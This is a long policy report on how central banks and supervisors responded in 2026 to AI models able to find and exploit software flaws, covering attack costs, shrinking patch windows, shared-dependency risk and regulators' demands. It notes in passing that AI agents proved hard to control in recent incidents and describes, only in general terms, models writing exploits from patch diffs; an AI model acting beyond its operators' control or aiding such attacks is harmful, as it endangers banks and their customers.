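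Anthropic had received many requests from other countries for Mythos or for information about it, but had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to Retail Banker International, which also drew on the Financial Times. Instead, Anthropic agreed to give high-level briefings on the model to some foreign authorities, including the European Commission.

Figueiredo and Gerace (2026), in *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*, reported on 20 May that an FSB official had responded to the story by saying the board welcomed contact with AI developers to help financial firms understand and handle the cyber risks. This response is consistent with a planned briefing by Anthropic but does not confirm one.

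The FSB members' meeting in London on 1 June, two weeks after the report, would have been an obvious occasion for a presentation by Anthropic. In its account of the meeting, the Financial Stability Board (2026) listed frontier AI and the conflict in the Middle East as the two new developments that had complicated the risks to the financial system. The members thought that frontier AI models might sharply increase cyber risks, and that rushed or badly executed patching could add to the problems. The board did not mention a presentation by Anthropic, and Bailey did not mention one in his July letter either, although he described the Bank's work through the FSB and its direct contacts with AI companies.

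Anthropic reportedly agreed to give the briefing, but whether it did is not publicly known. The FSB does not have to announce who speaks to its members in private, so the briefing may have taken place without an announcement.

Bailey most wanted British banks to be able to check their own systems with Mythos, which a briefing would not have let them do. On 29 May he told Bloomberg TV that they still had no access. Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, he said, but the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Milliken (2026), in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, added that some security experts now considered the fears of unrestrained hacking overstated. Bailey was no less worried, and argued that no country could deal with the danger by protecting only its own banks, "because they're all so heavily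 interconnected". In July he told MPs that AI had risen "very rapidly" in the Bank's ranking of risks as it decided where to put its staff, according to the Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2026).

### How much did each channel matter?

Anthropic's direct contact with governments probably mattered most at the start, and mostly in the United States. Bessent and Powell's meeting with the bankers on the day of the announcement would have been hard to arrange if the Treasury had first heard of the model that morning. This evidence is circumstantial, because the leak 12 days earlier could also have alerted officials. Authorities kept relying on the company's information long afterwards. In his July letter, Bailey cited Anthropic's count of 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which he described as a claim.

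Banks that had access to the model seem to have played a much smaller part in raising the alarm. JPMorganChase had access from the beginning, but none of the reports suggest that it warned the authorities. It was more important in corroborating the warning. During the week of the spring meetings, Dimon said that Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", so officials no longer had to rely solely on Anthropic and AISI. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY also got access. Banks without it had to learn what they could from their suppliers. The Dutch bank ING, for example, was talking to technology companies in Glasswing and putting protective measures in place, S&P Global reported.

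Bankers with access to Mythos often sounded calmer than officials without it. JPMorganChase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors on 14 April that the new models were part of "a continuum" the bank had been dealing with for a long time. Two days later Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". They may have been right, and they knew more about the model than most regulators did. But they were speaking on earnings calls, where executives have good reason to reassure shareholders.

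Cyber agencies mainly helped central banks understand the news and decide how to respond. The NCSC gave the Bank of England threat intelligence and technical advice. In May it joined AISI, financial firms and regulators at a meeting of the industry group that the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, a trade association, and then helped write the group's guidance. But Bailey dated the Bank's focus on frontier AI and cyber risk from the release of Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic's announcement prompted it, rather than a warning from the NCSC. The Singaporean agency's advisory also came out eight days after the announcement. Cyber agencies may have warned central banks more than the public record shows, since intelligence agencies seldom disclose their warnings.

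The warning reached the most people through the press. Bloomberg reported on a private American meeting within two days, so foreign officials without access to Mythos could learn how seriously Washington was taking the model. Many of them probably relied mainly on news reports and Anthropic's publications until AISI's evaluation appeared. But the amount of coverage made it seem that more was known than really was, because many articles repeated a single report by Bloomberg, Reuters or the Financial Times. The stories about the FSB briefing, for instance, all relied on the Financial Times' anonymous sources.

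News outlets also introduced mistakes as they repeated the story. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* dated Bailey's Columbia speech to 15 April and placed the US Treasury meeting shortly after it. That order makes US officials appear to have followed Bailey's lead, but they had met the bankers a week before he spoke.

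## How does a software flaw become a financial stability problem?

By the summer of 2026 finance officials had heard a great deal about software flaws, but they still had to explain how one could lead to a financial crisis. Three detailed attempts appeared that summer. In June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) set out the views of a group of IMF staff in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published the analysis behind its formal warning, and Aldasoro and colleagues published their BIS paper on Mythos.

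All three describe roughly the same chain of events. AI makes flaws easier to find, and attackers exploit them before banks can install patches, so more break-ins succeed. Because banks share software and suppliers, many of them are disrupted at once, and payments or settlement stop. People lose confidence and move their money, and banks run short of cash. Adrian and colleagues were less worried about new kinds of attack than about familiar attacks happening faster and in more places at once. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps but much weaker for the later ones.

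### Cheaper attacks

Hacking suits AI models unusually well, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, because it gives faster feedback than most other kinds of work. Each step of an attack produces something a model can read, such as an error message, a log or a piece of code. This output shows immediately whether the step worked, and the model can try something else if it did not.

They also estimated that a full attack, which uses about 100 million tokens, would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview at mid-2026 prices, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Other frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much. Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek, could cost as little as $50–$100.

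These figures are the cost of running a model, whether or not the attack succeeds. AISI also allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step range, and Mythos finished 3 of 10 attempts at first and 6 of 10 later. At those rates, an attacker would spend roughly $8,000–$33,000 per successful attack. The $50 figure is more doubtful. The test results that Aldasoro and colleagues reproduce do not include Grok or DeepSeek, so they give no evidence that such models could finish the attack.

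At $5,000, using a model was not obviously cheaper than hiring a person. The ESRB estimated that the same range would take a human about 20 hours, which comes to $4,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. But few people have the necessary skills and most of them have legal jobs, while anyone with access to a model can run a hundred copies of it. The price has also fallen quickly. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's much harder range cost $168.

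Defenders can use the same models, but a bank has to protect all its systems all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a tool that makes this cheaper to find can therefore favour attackers, even if both sides adopt it equally fast. Defenders may also need to buy more computing power to detect more cheap attacks. In November, Wendelborn's study for the ECB, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), even banks with strong security were at risk, partly because access to advanced models was unequal.

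The argument about unequal costs is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference. It also applies best to the initial break-in. Once inside a well-run network, the attacker has to get past several more barriers without setting off an alarm, and the defender may need to detect only one of those attempts.

### The shrinking patch window

Banks rank software flaws by severity and likelihood of being exploited, fix the worst ones quickly and leave the rest for later. This approach works if attackers take a while to write an exploit.

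The ESRB feared that this delay was disappearing, and that patches themselves would help attackers. Anyone can compare a program before and after an update, and the lines that changed show where the flaw was. A model can then write an exploit to use against organisations that have not yet installed the patch. The ESRB reported that models could do all this in much less than a day. A bank might then face what the ESRB called an "unpatchable" window, in which it would have to test and install a patch faster than an attacker could use that patch to build an exploit.

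Rushing out fixes is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated total of more than $5 billion. EU rules require banks to test and document changes to their systems before making them. The ESRB acknowledged that these rules, which exist to prevent outages, may slow down urgent repairs. Banks also cannot simply concentrate on the worst flaws, because AI models can combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

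The tests of exploit writing support the claim about speed, but the ESRB relied on reports of what models could do, not on observed attacks against banks. Adrian and colleagues offer evidence from real attacks by reproducing a chart from the website Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it. That average has fallen sharply since 2018, while attackers have exploited a growing share of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

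Most of that fall happened before frontier models could write good exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause. The chart also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody ever exploited. If it sorts flaws by year of disclosure, the recent averages are bound to look short, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 that takes two years to exploit isn't in the data yet. The patch window was probably shrinking anyway, and AI is likely to shrink it further. In October, attackers broke into decoy servers within five days of the emergency PHP fixes. Many banks would struggle to test and install a patch everywhere in that time.

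### More successful break-ins

A shorter patch window should lead to more break-ins, but this is harder to show. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's figures for 2025, when attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more activity by attackers using AI than in 2024. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its count depends on how well it recognises the use of AI.

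Aldasoro and colleagues found that confirmed data breaches worldwide jumped in 2025, and that automated breaches became more common. They warned that the data are incomplete and show more about the type of incident than about the tools, since attackers do not report what they used. All these figures also predate Mythos. Britain's NCSC reported a more recent rise in AI-driven attacks in November, but published no count.

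There is better evidence that banks have weaknesses to exploit. In its annual review, the ECB found deficiencies in cyber security and other technology at 92% of the banks it supervises, and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks as AI threats loom*). But a deficiency may be only an incomplete inventory, and most of these banks kept running without a serious incident.

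In May, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) described two things that still protected banks. Few people had access to the most capable models, and the closed, specialised software used in finance would be harder to attack than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. Adrian and colleagues added that models can work with old or unusual programming languages that few human hackers know, so banks can no longer rely on the obscurity of their older systems to protect them.

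So far the argument is about individual banks. If it is right, each bank should expect more security problems and spend more to prevent them, but those problems would not by themselves endanger the financial system.

### Why sharing software matters

A weakness becomes a danger to the financial system as a whole when many banks share it. Adrian and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Banks may run separate copies of the same program, such as an operating system or an open-source library, so that one exploit works against all of them. Or they may buy a service from the same company, such as a cloud provider, so that an attack on that company disrupts them all.

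Suppose twenty banks each have a 5% chance of a severe outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the number of banks hit in a year follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* outages is C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of twenty. The chances of zero to four outages add up to about 99.74%, which leaves about 0.26% for five or more.

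Suppose instead that all twenty banks depend on one component, which has a 5% chance of failing each year and takes them all down when it does. The chance of five or more outages is 5%, almost twenty times higher. The expected number of outages is one a year in both cases, because 20 × 5% = 1. The table also includes a mixed case, in which the shared component has a 1% chance of failing and the banks' own problems bring each bank's total risk up to 5%.

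| Illustrative case | Expected outages a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outages | 1 | 64% | 0.26% |
| Mixed case | 1 | 57% | 1.1% |
| One shared component | 1 | 5% | 5% |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 5% risk at each bank in all three cases, and would notice the difference only by looking at what the banks have in common. When all the risk is shared, nineteen years out of twenty pass with no outage, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of how bad the next event will be. In the mixed case, which is the most realistic, a fairly small shared risk still makes a mass outage about four times as likely.

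Cheap attacks could also cause outages at many banks at once, even if the banks share no component. The ESRB calls this "systematic" risk. Among 20 banks with independent risks, doubling each bank's chance of an outage from 5% to 10% would raise the chance of five or more outages from 0.26% to 4.3%.

Unlike in the example, a single exploit would rarely stop every bank, because real banks configure the same software differently and some patch it sooner than others. But adding more banks would not reduce the shared risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that share an underlying model. As the number of agents grows, their separate failures average out, but the average loss in the worst cases never falls below a minimum set by the shared failure. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal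 capacity, treat an accidental cyber event, such as a bad software update, in the same way.

The MOVEit flaw and CrowdStrike's faulty update each hit a great many organisations at once, which is good evidence for this link. Finding the next shared weakness in advance is harder. EU banks have to register their technology suppliers, but the ESRB pointed out that the register may miss a component inside a product from a supplier's supplier. AI is adding more dependencies of this kind. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) described ECB research showing that firms using the same AI technology may share a risk even if they use it for different tasks.

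### Who pays to look for shared flaws?

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that banks will not search enough for shared flaws, because the bank that pays for a search gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, again for illustration, that a thorough search of the shared component costs $1 million and would save each of the twenty banks $200,000 in expected losses. The search would save the group $4 million, but a bank that paid for it alone would lose $800,000, so each bank would prefer to wait for another to do it.

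Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for public action. Aldasoro and colleagues used it to argue for coordinating searches for flaws and sharing the results. They also cited a report that most bug bounty programmes, through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, were cutting their payments because AI could now find so many. That would make private searching even less attractive. Nagaraj and Lee reach a related result in their model, where firms spend too little on prevention because each ignores the danger it poses to other firms. The shortfall is larger when trouble can spread further between firms.

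But cheap AI could also reduce the problem. If a model cut the cost of the search in the example to $100,000, each bank would have a reason to pay for it on its own. Anthropic also paid for much of the early searching when it gave Glasswing's members free use of Mythos. The remaining work is mostly checking the results and writing patches, and it often falls to volunteers who maintain open-source software and receive none of the banks' savings.

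### From an outage to a run

Banks pay one another throughout the day, and each relies partly on incoming payments to make its own. If several large banks cannot send payments, healthy banks may run short of money. The New York Fed's 2020 simulation suggested that the effect could be large even if only one of the biggest banks stopped paying. The ESRB was most concerned about payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories, because the banks that depend on them often have no alternative.

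Adrian and colleagues mention two interruptions caused by technical failures rather than attacks. In August 2023 a fault stopped the Bank of England's system for large sterling payments, and in February 2025 an outage hit TARGET, which settles payments and securities trades in euros. These cases show that a fault in one system can disrupt important markets, but that operators can restore service before a crisis develops. An attacker could make recovery much slower by corrupting records or breaking in again.

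The next steps are mostly conjecture. A bank that does not receive the money it expects has to borrow or sell assets. If many banks sell the same bonds at once, prices fall and other holders lose money too, a process the IMF warned of as "fire-sale dynamics". Customers may also move their deposits before they know whether their own bank is affected. Nagaraj and Lee cite work by Duffie and Younger on this kind of "cyber run", in which an attack destroys confidence and the loss of confidence spreads as it would in an ordinary bank run. The ESRB thought several short outages might be enough if they happened together or kept recurring, because people would begin to see the whole system as fragile.

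No cyber attack has yet set off a run on this scale. In the closest evidence so far, the IMF found in 2024 that some small American banks lost modest amounts of deposits after attacks. An outage can delay a run at the bank it hits, because customers who cannot log in cannot withdraw their money. They might rush to withdraw it once service returns, or customers of other banks might panic first.

Central banks can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, and euro area banks have plenty of liquid assets, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). This makes a shortage of cash alone less dangerous. But a loan doesn't help a bank recover its customers' correct balances after somebody has altered them, and a central bank needs working systems to deliver the money. Adrian and colleagues wanted central banks to plan for emergency lending during a cyber attack, and authorities to run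 exercises that combine technical failures with their effects on capital and liquidity, because operational trouble and market panic may now worsen each other faster than officials are used to. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England plans to add frontier AI threats to its 2027 operational resilience stress test.

### Three imagined attacks on Europe

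The ESRB wrote three scenarios to show how these links might fit together. It gave no probabilities and did not intend them as predictions.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models, or illegal copies of them, to rob smaller banks, investment firms and companies that hold crypto-assets. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic losses and some go bankrupt. Most banks lose little, but one fails and the authorities have to take it over. Frightened customers then move their deposits from small banks to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them. The financial system keeps working, but smaller firms are permanently weaker.

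In another scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them for spying. Within three months they have hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems and mostly dismiss it as noise, while central banks remain convinced that nobody has got in. Payments continue normally, but over the following years foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from European banks.

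The most severe scenario involves a state that wants to disrupt the financial system. Intelligence services learn that the state has obtained a frontier model, but expect it to attack defence companies and power and water systems. Instead, it breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems. When the state fears that the model is about to leak to the public, it attacks early and spreads false information to frighten people. It also leaks the model itself so that criminals and activists join in. The backup arrangements cannot cope, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

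Only this last scenario ends in a systemic crisis in the usual sense. It requires a hostile government willing to accept the consequences, a serious intelligence failure and a successful attack on several well-protected systems at once. The ESRB also assumes that the backups fail, although whether they would fail is probably what a central bank would most need to know. The criminal scenario requires far fewer things to go wrong and is closer to what cyber agencies were already seeing, but its damage is mostly confined to weaker firms.

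### Why has no cyber attack caused a financial crisis?

Sceptics can point out that the financial system has survived decades of attacks on banks, and the authorities accept this. The ESRB described most past incidents as "idiosyncratic and localised", and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in November that the British financial system had been resilient, even though cyber and operational risks had risen significantly.

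The ESRB replied that this record depended on conditions that AI could change. Attacks rarely succeeded or overlapped, and coordinating one against many institutions took a lot of time and money. If AI models make such attacks cheap and easy to coordinate, the record will be a poor guide to future risk.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that the record of past attacks was never a good guide to the worst case. Most attackers have been criminals, who prefer easy targets and do not want to provoke a government, so they have little reason to attack the best-defended systems at the centre of finance. A state that wants disruption cares much less about the effort and risk, so the worst outcomes would come from a kind of attacker who rarely appears in the data. This conclusion comes from a model whose numbers are only illustrative, but it fits what is known about criminals' motives.

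The reply has a weakness. A few states have had excellent hackers for many years, yet none has brought down another country's financial system, so lack of skill cannot be the reason. They may fear retaliation or damage to their own banks, and AI does not obviously change either. There is more reason to worry about governments and groups that have the motive but have so far lacked the skill. It is hard to say how many there are, and none of the three texts gives an estimate.

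NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russia, is some evidence for both sides. It spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017, and research that Nagaraj and Lee cite traced the damage along supply chains from the companies it hit to their customers. A state's attack can therefore do great harm to firms that are not involved in the conflict, though even NotPetya did not cause a financial crisis.

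### Won't the same tools protect banks?

The other main objection is that banks and software makers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The authorities largely agree. Adrian and colleagues describe how AI helps banks spot intruders, detect fraud, isolate infected machines and search their own code. The IMF pointed out that AI can also catch mistakes while programmers are still writing the software, so banks never have to patch them. Firefox's sixfold rise in security fixes shows how quickly a well-staffed software maker can use the new models.

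Unlike Firefox's developers, who control their own code, most banks have to wait for their suppliers to fix their products, and some open-source projects have too few people to keep up. Older systems may be almost impossible to secure because nobody designed them with security in mind. Smaller banks have a further disadvantage because much of the cost of specialists and tools is the same for a bank of any size. Adrian and colleagues add that poorer countries rely more on small suppliers of custom-made software, which are often slow to issue patches. For these reasons, a tool that finds flaws equally well for attackers and defenders may still help attackers more at first.

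Banks can reduce this risk without finding every flaw. Adrian and colleagues emphasise dividing networks into separate parts and limiting what each user can reach, so that an intruder who gets into one system cannot easily enter the next. These measures are expensive, but they work against flaws that nobody has discovered yet and make a break-in less likely to interrupt payments.

The ESRB expected defenders to gain more than attackers from AI in the long run, as it believed they had from earlier technologies. It worried about the short to medium term, when attackers would have a "decisive" advantage. It did not say how many years the advantage would last.

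## What did financial authorities require of banks, and where did they differ?

Financial authorities mostly told banks to do what the rules already required, but much faster. Crisanto and colleagues, who compared the responses of 11 jurisdictions in September 2026 for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, found that authorities were tightening their expectations under existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience rather than writing a new set of rules for AI. Supervisors generally wanted boards to take charge of the problem and banks to install patches sooner, watch their suppliers more closely and recover faster from successful attacks.

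This fairly describes what the authorities wrote, but it leaves out large differences in how much they demanded and makes their agreement look more independent than it was. The ECB attached a reading list to its July letter to banks that included Britain's joint statement, British industry guidance, an advisory from Singapore's cyber agency and the Five Eyes statement. Authorities were borrowing from one another, so the similarity of their advice is weak evidence that each had separately reached the right answer.

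The table compares the main instruments. The entries for the United States and Asia-Pacific rely largely on Crisanto and colleagues' review.

| Place | Instrument | Legal force | Deadline | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Joint statement, 15 May | Expectations under existing rules | None reported | Prepare boards, systems and suppliers for faster attacks |
| Britain | Industry guidance, June | Voluntary | None reported | Be ready to fix flaws in days or hours |
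| EU | ESRB warning, published 7 July | Formal warning, no new duties for banks | None reported | Take the systemic danger into account |
| Euro area | ECB letter, 7 July | Supervisory expectation based on DORA | 31 October | Submit an action plan |
| United States | Federal Reserve speech and testimony, May and June | None | None | No formal demand |
| United States | Executive order creating a clearing house for flaws | No new duty for banks reported | None reported | Cooperate on finding and fixing flaws |
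| New York | Guidance from the state regulator | Guidance | None reported | Reduce exposure, detect attacks, recover |
| Hong Kong | Circular, June | Supervisory expectation | None reported | Review defences against attacks at machine speed |
| Singapore | Task force with the banks | Cooperation | None reported | Share information and develop guidance |
| Japan | Request from the regulator and central bank | Formal request | None reported | Take short-term protective measures |
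| Australia | Letters, 30 April and 8 May | Expectations under existing rules | None reported | Strengthen basic defences and patch faster |

### Britain

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the finance ministry issued their joint statement on 15 May. It covered five areas: governance, finding and managing vulnerabilities, suppliers, protecting networks and data, and recovery. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the authorities saw frontier models as a step change in capability and wanted firms to act in all five areas.

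The regulators wanted firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work as fast as an AI-driven attack. For recovery, the FCA's website refers firms to effective practices that the regulators published in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. This reuse of earlier advice supports Crisanto and colleagues' finding.

The industry group that the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance followed with voluntary guidance in June. The guidance was more specific about the time available to fix a flaw, which the group expected to shrink from weeks to days and, in some cases, hours. The group otherwise agreed with the regulators that most of the necessary controls were established practice.

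In May the authorities wrote that the models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bank was more careful by 9 July, when Bailey (2026) wrote to Parliament that success in simulated networks did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. Other evidence suggested that they still struggled to work persistently and without detection, and they could be expensive to use at scale. Both descriptions can be true, because a model may beat an expert at a task without being able to carry out a whole attack, but a bank director who read only the first would have had a more alarming picture.

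Despite this uncertainty, Bailey did not ask less of banks. He expected some of the limits to disappear, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had considered three scenarios for how quickly that might happen. The danger varied between scenarios, but in each one banks might have many more flaws to assess and fix. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), which sets out the committee's views, concluded that recent advances had already increased the risks to financial stability.

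British firms must plan for disruption that is "severe but plausible". Bailey argued that frontier AI had made more severe scenarios plausible, because attacks could be faster, larger and more complex. So the regulators could make the rule harder to meet without changing its wording. A bank that had planned to restore one damaged system over several days might now need to show that it could restore several at once.

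He was also considering changes that might go beyond the existing standard. For the systems behind the most important services, the Bank might expect firms to be able to do a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. Another possibility was a stand-in facility that could deliver a minimum level of service while the main system was down. The Bank planned to consult on cyber risk management, including frontier AI. UK Finance noted that the Bank was also considering AI scenarios for CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on banks, and for a related scheme.

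Members of Parliament asked Bailey on 14 July whether he still thought the existing risk frameworks were adequate. The Treasury Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that he separated the cyber threat from the risks of banks' own use of AI but did not answer directly. His letter five days earlier suggests he had doubts, at least about whether banks could recover quickly enough.

By the November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England saw cyber and operational risks as "a more prominent threat to financial stability" because of more sophisticated AI agents and better open-weight models. It also cited recent incidents that showed how hard AI agents were to control. In July, Bailey had named restricted access to the best models as one of the limits on the threat, but better open-weight models weaken that protection.

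### The euro area

The ECB began with public appeals. On 13 May, Frank Elderson, vice chair of its supervisory board, urged euro area banks to prepare quickly for attacks using Mythos or similar tools (Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). The banks still had no access to Mythos, but the ECB wanted them to search for flaws, even minor ones, with the AI tools they already had.

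On 7 July, Claudia Buch, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the 110 banks the ECB supervises directly, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each bank had to submit a plan by 31 October with concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable.

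The letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) divided the work into urgent and longer-term measures. Banks should first protect systems reachable from the internet, speed up patching, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could cope. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology, divide their networks into separate parts and practise recovering from several kinds of attack. One suggested exercise involved fast, high-volume attacks, and another involved a previously unknown flaw that compromised many systems.

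The most practical demand may have been to fix known weaknesses, which banks could do without access to Mythos. Buch wanted banks to deal without delay with the weaknesses that the ECB had already found during inspections and in a 2024 cyber resilience stress test. The annual review that Walker reported in November suggests that banks still had much to fix.

The ECB also reduced some of its own demands so that banks could concentrate on this work. It moved the deadline for its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and was willing to adjust inspections case by case. The same technology specialists had to handle these requests and the urgent plan, so asking for the plan without postponing anything else might have slowed the repairs.

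Buch set an October deadline for the banks' plans but let the banks decide how quickly to install patches. A bank could therefore submit an ambitious timetable on time and still fall behind, so much depends on the supervisory teams that monitor each bank. On 9 November the ECB told euro area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share examples of good practice with the industry (ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026)).

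Buch also cited the ESRB's formal warning as a reason for banks to act immediately. The warning created no new legal duties for banks, but Osborne Clarke's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications (TMT)* (2026) described its effect as "intensified supervisory expectations". The ESAs (2026), the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities, supported the warning and called the existing rules, including DORA and the AI Act, "a solid foundation".

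National authorities in the EU added their own measures. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division to carry out "IT spotlight" inspections, which are much shorter than full reviews. Spain's central bank wanted banks to improve quality control when developing new software. BaFin's response is unusual because it also sped up the supervisor's own work. Even accurate findings from a full inspection can be out of date by the time anyone acts on them.

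### The United States

American regulators had alerted the largest banks first, at the Treasury meeting on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but they put much less in writing. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that US regulators had still set no formal expectations when the ECB pressed banks in late May to fix their technology faster.

On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for supervisors to keep up with developments, coordinate across government and talk regularly with banks of all sizes, Crisanto and colleagues report. She also wanted to review the rules in light of the industry's comments. On 4 June she told a US House committee that frontier models had "dramatically accelerated" the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to have the flexibility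 to adopt AI in ways that suited their businesses.

The White House concentrated on coordination. A presidential order on AI created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to organise the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gave eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's cyber security tools. A clearing house could be more useful than another letter to banks if it stops hundreds of organisations from separately checking the same flaw. But organisations would still have to install the patches themselves, and the clearing house's value depends on whether companies share what they find.

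New York was closer to the European approach. Its Department of Financial Services supervises many banks and insurers and already had binding cyber rules. It issued guidance for periods of heightened cyber threat, including when frontier models that materially change the risks are released. The department asked firms to consider reducing the number of ways into their systems, improving detection and preparing to respond and recover. This gave them more detailed written advice on frontier AI than the Federal Reserve had offered.

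The difference between the American and ECB approaches may partly reflect access to Mythos. Several large American banks were using it by May, and Free Malaysia Today reported that they were racing to fix dozens of weaknesses it had found. American officials could learn from those banks and talk to Anthropic. The ECB's banks had no access then, so the ECB had fewer options beyond its supervisory powers. Politics probably mattered too. Bowman's emphasis on flexibility and industry feedback suggests that she would have been reluctant to issue detailed demands even without that access.

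American banks still had to deal with the problem under their existing obligations, but without new federal expectations it was harder for them to know how much faster their regulators wanted them to act. Large banks with access to the model could probably work this out for themselves, but small banks that depended on outside suppliers had a greater need for clear instructions.

### Asia and Australia

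Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan each formed groups that brought together banks, officials and technical experts. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority helped set up a task force to exchange information about threats, while Singapore's central bank formed one with the country's banking association to share ways of using AI for defence. Japan's financial regulator, finance ministry and central bank called a meeting with the industry, and the regulator launched a working group that included technology firms.

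A bank gains little by telling others about a flaw it has paid to find. These groups address that problem, which letters to individual banks largely do not. A trusted group makes sharing easier, but a bank may still hesitate to reveal its own weaknesses to competitors or to a regulator who is present.

Hong Kong and Japan also made direct requests. In June the Hong Kong authority told banks in a circular to review their defences on the assumption that attackers could work at the speed and scale of machines. It was also developing a new framework for testing how well banks respond to attacks and recover from them. Japan's regulator and central bank formally asked financial institutions to take short-term measures, and the finance minister called for faster patching.

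Australia's regulators relied more on letters. APRA, the bank supervisor, told the industry in a letter on 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. ASIC, the securities regulator, published an open letter on 8 May asking firms to patch faster, expose fewer systems to attack and test whether their main controls still worked. Both regulators then held discussions with the industry and in August published what they had learned, with a checklist for boards and executives.

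Besides attacks, APRA was concerned about "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from a frontier AI model it relies on. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey described this risk in a speech on 24 June, shortly after the US export directive of 12 June had cut off Anthropic's foreign users. A bank that uses one of these models to search for flaws therefore needs another way to do that work if it loses access.

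### How far does "no new regime" go?

None of the four cases contradicts Crisanto and colleagues' main finding. Authorities had practical reasons to avoid new legislation. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, but it did not apply until January 2025. With a similar delay, a law written around the abilities of Mythos could be out of date long before it took effect. Banks also already had staff and procedures for following existing rules.

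Britain comes closest to an exception. If the Bank of England required a stand-in facility for some services, that would be a substantial new requirement, though it would cover fires and failed upgrades as well as AI-driven attacks. Crisanto and colleagues also saw a need for "targeted additions" where banks themselves use AI agents, including logs of what an agent has done, limits on the systems it can reach, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop it. But they presented these as extensions of the existing framework.

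Supervisors can put pressure on banks even when their expectations rest on old rules. Bailey told MPs in July that supervisors sometimes raise a bank's capital requirement when the bank shows that it cannot manage risk properly. He was speaking about risk management in general, and nobody had reported such a penalty for slow patching after Mythos. Still, because supervisors have this power, a letter from one can put more pressure on a bank than a formal warning from an adviser.

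The more important limit is who the rules cover. A bank supervisor can ask a bank why it took three weeks to install a patch, but it usually has much less power over the software maker, even if the patch took three months to write.

### Testing a patch against the clock

The authorities' demand for quick patching conflicts with rules that they or their predecessors wrote to prevent outages, under which banks should test each patch before installing it. Nathanaël Benjamin, an executive director at the Bank of England, reminded MPs that internal disruptions are more likely during software upgrades. The ESRB had acknowledged the same conflict in its warning.

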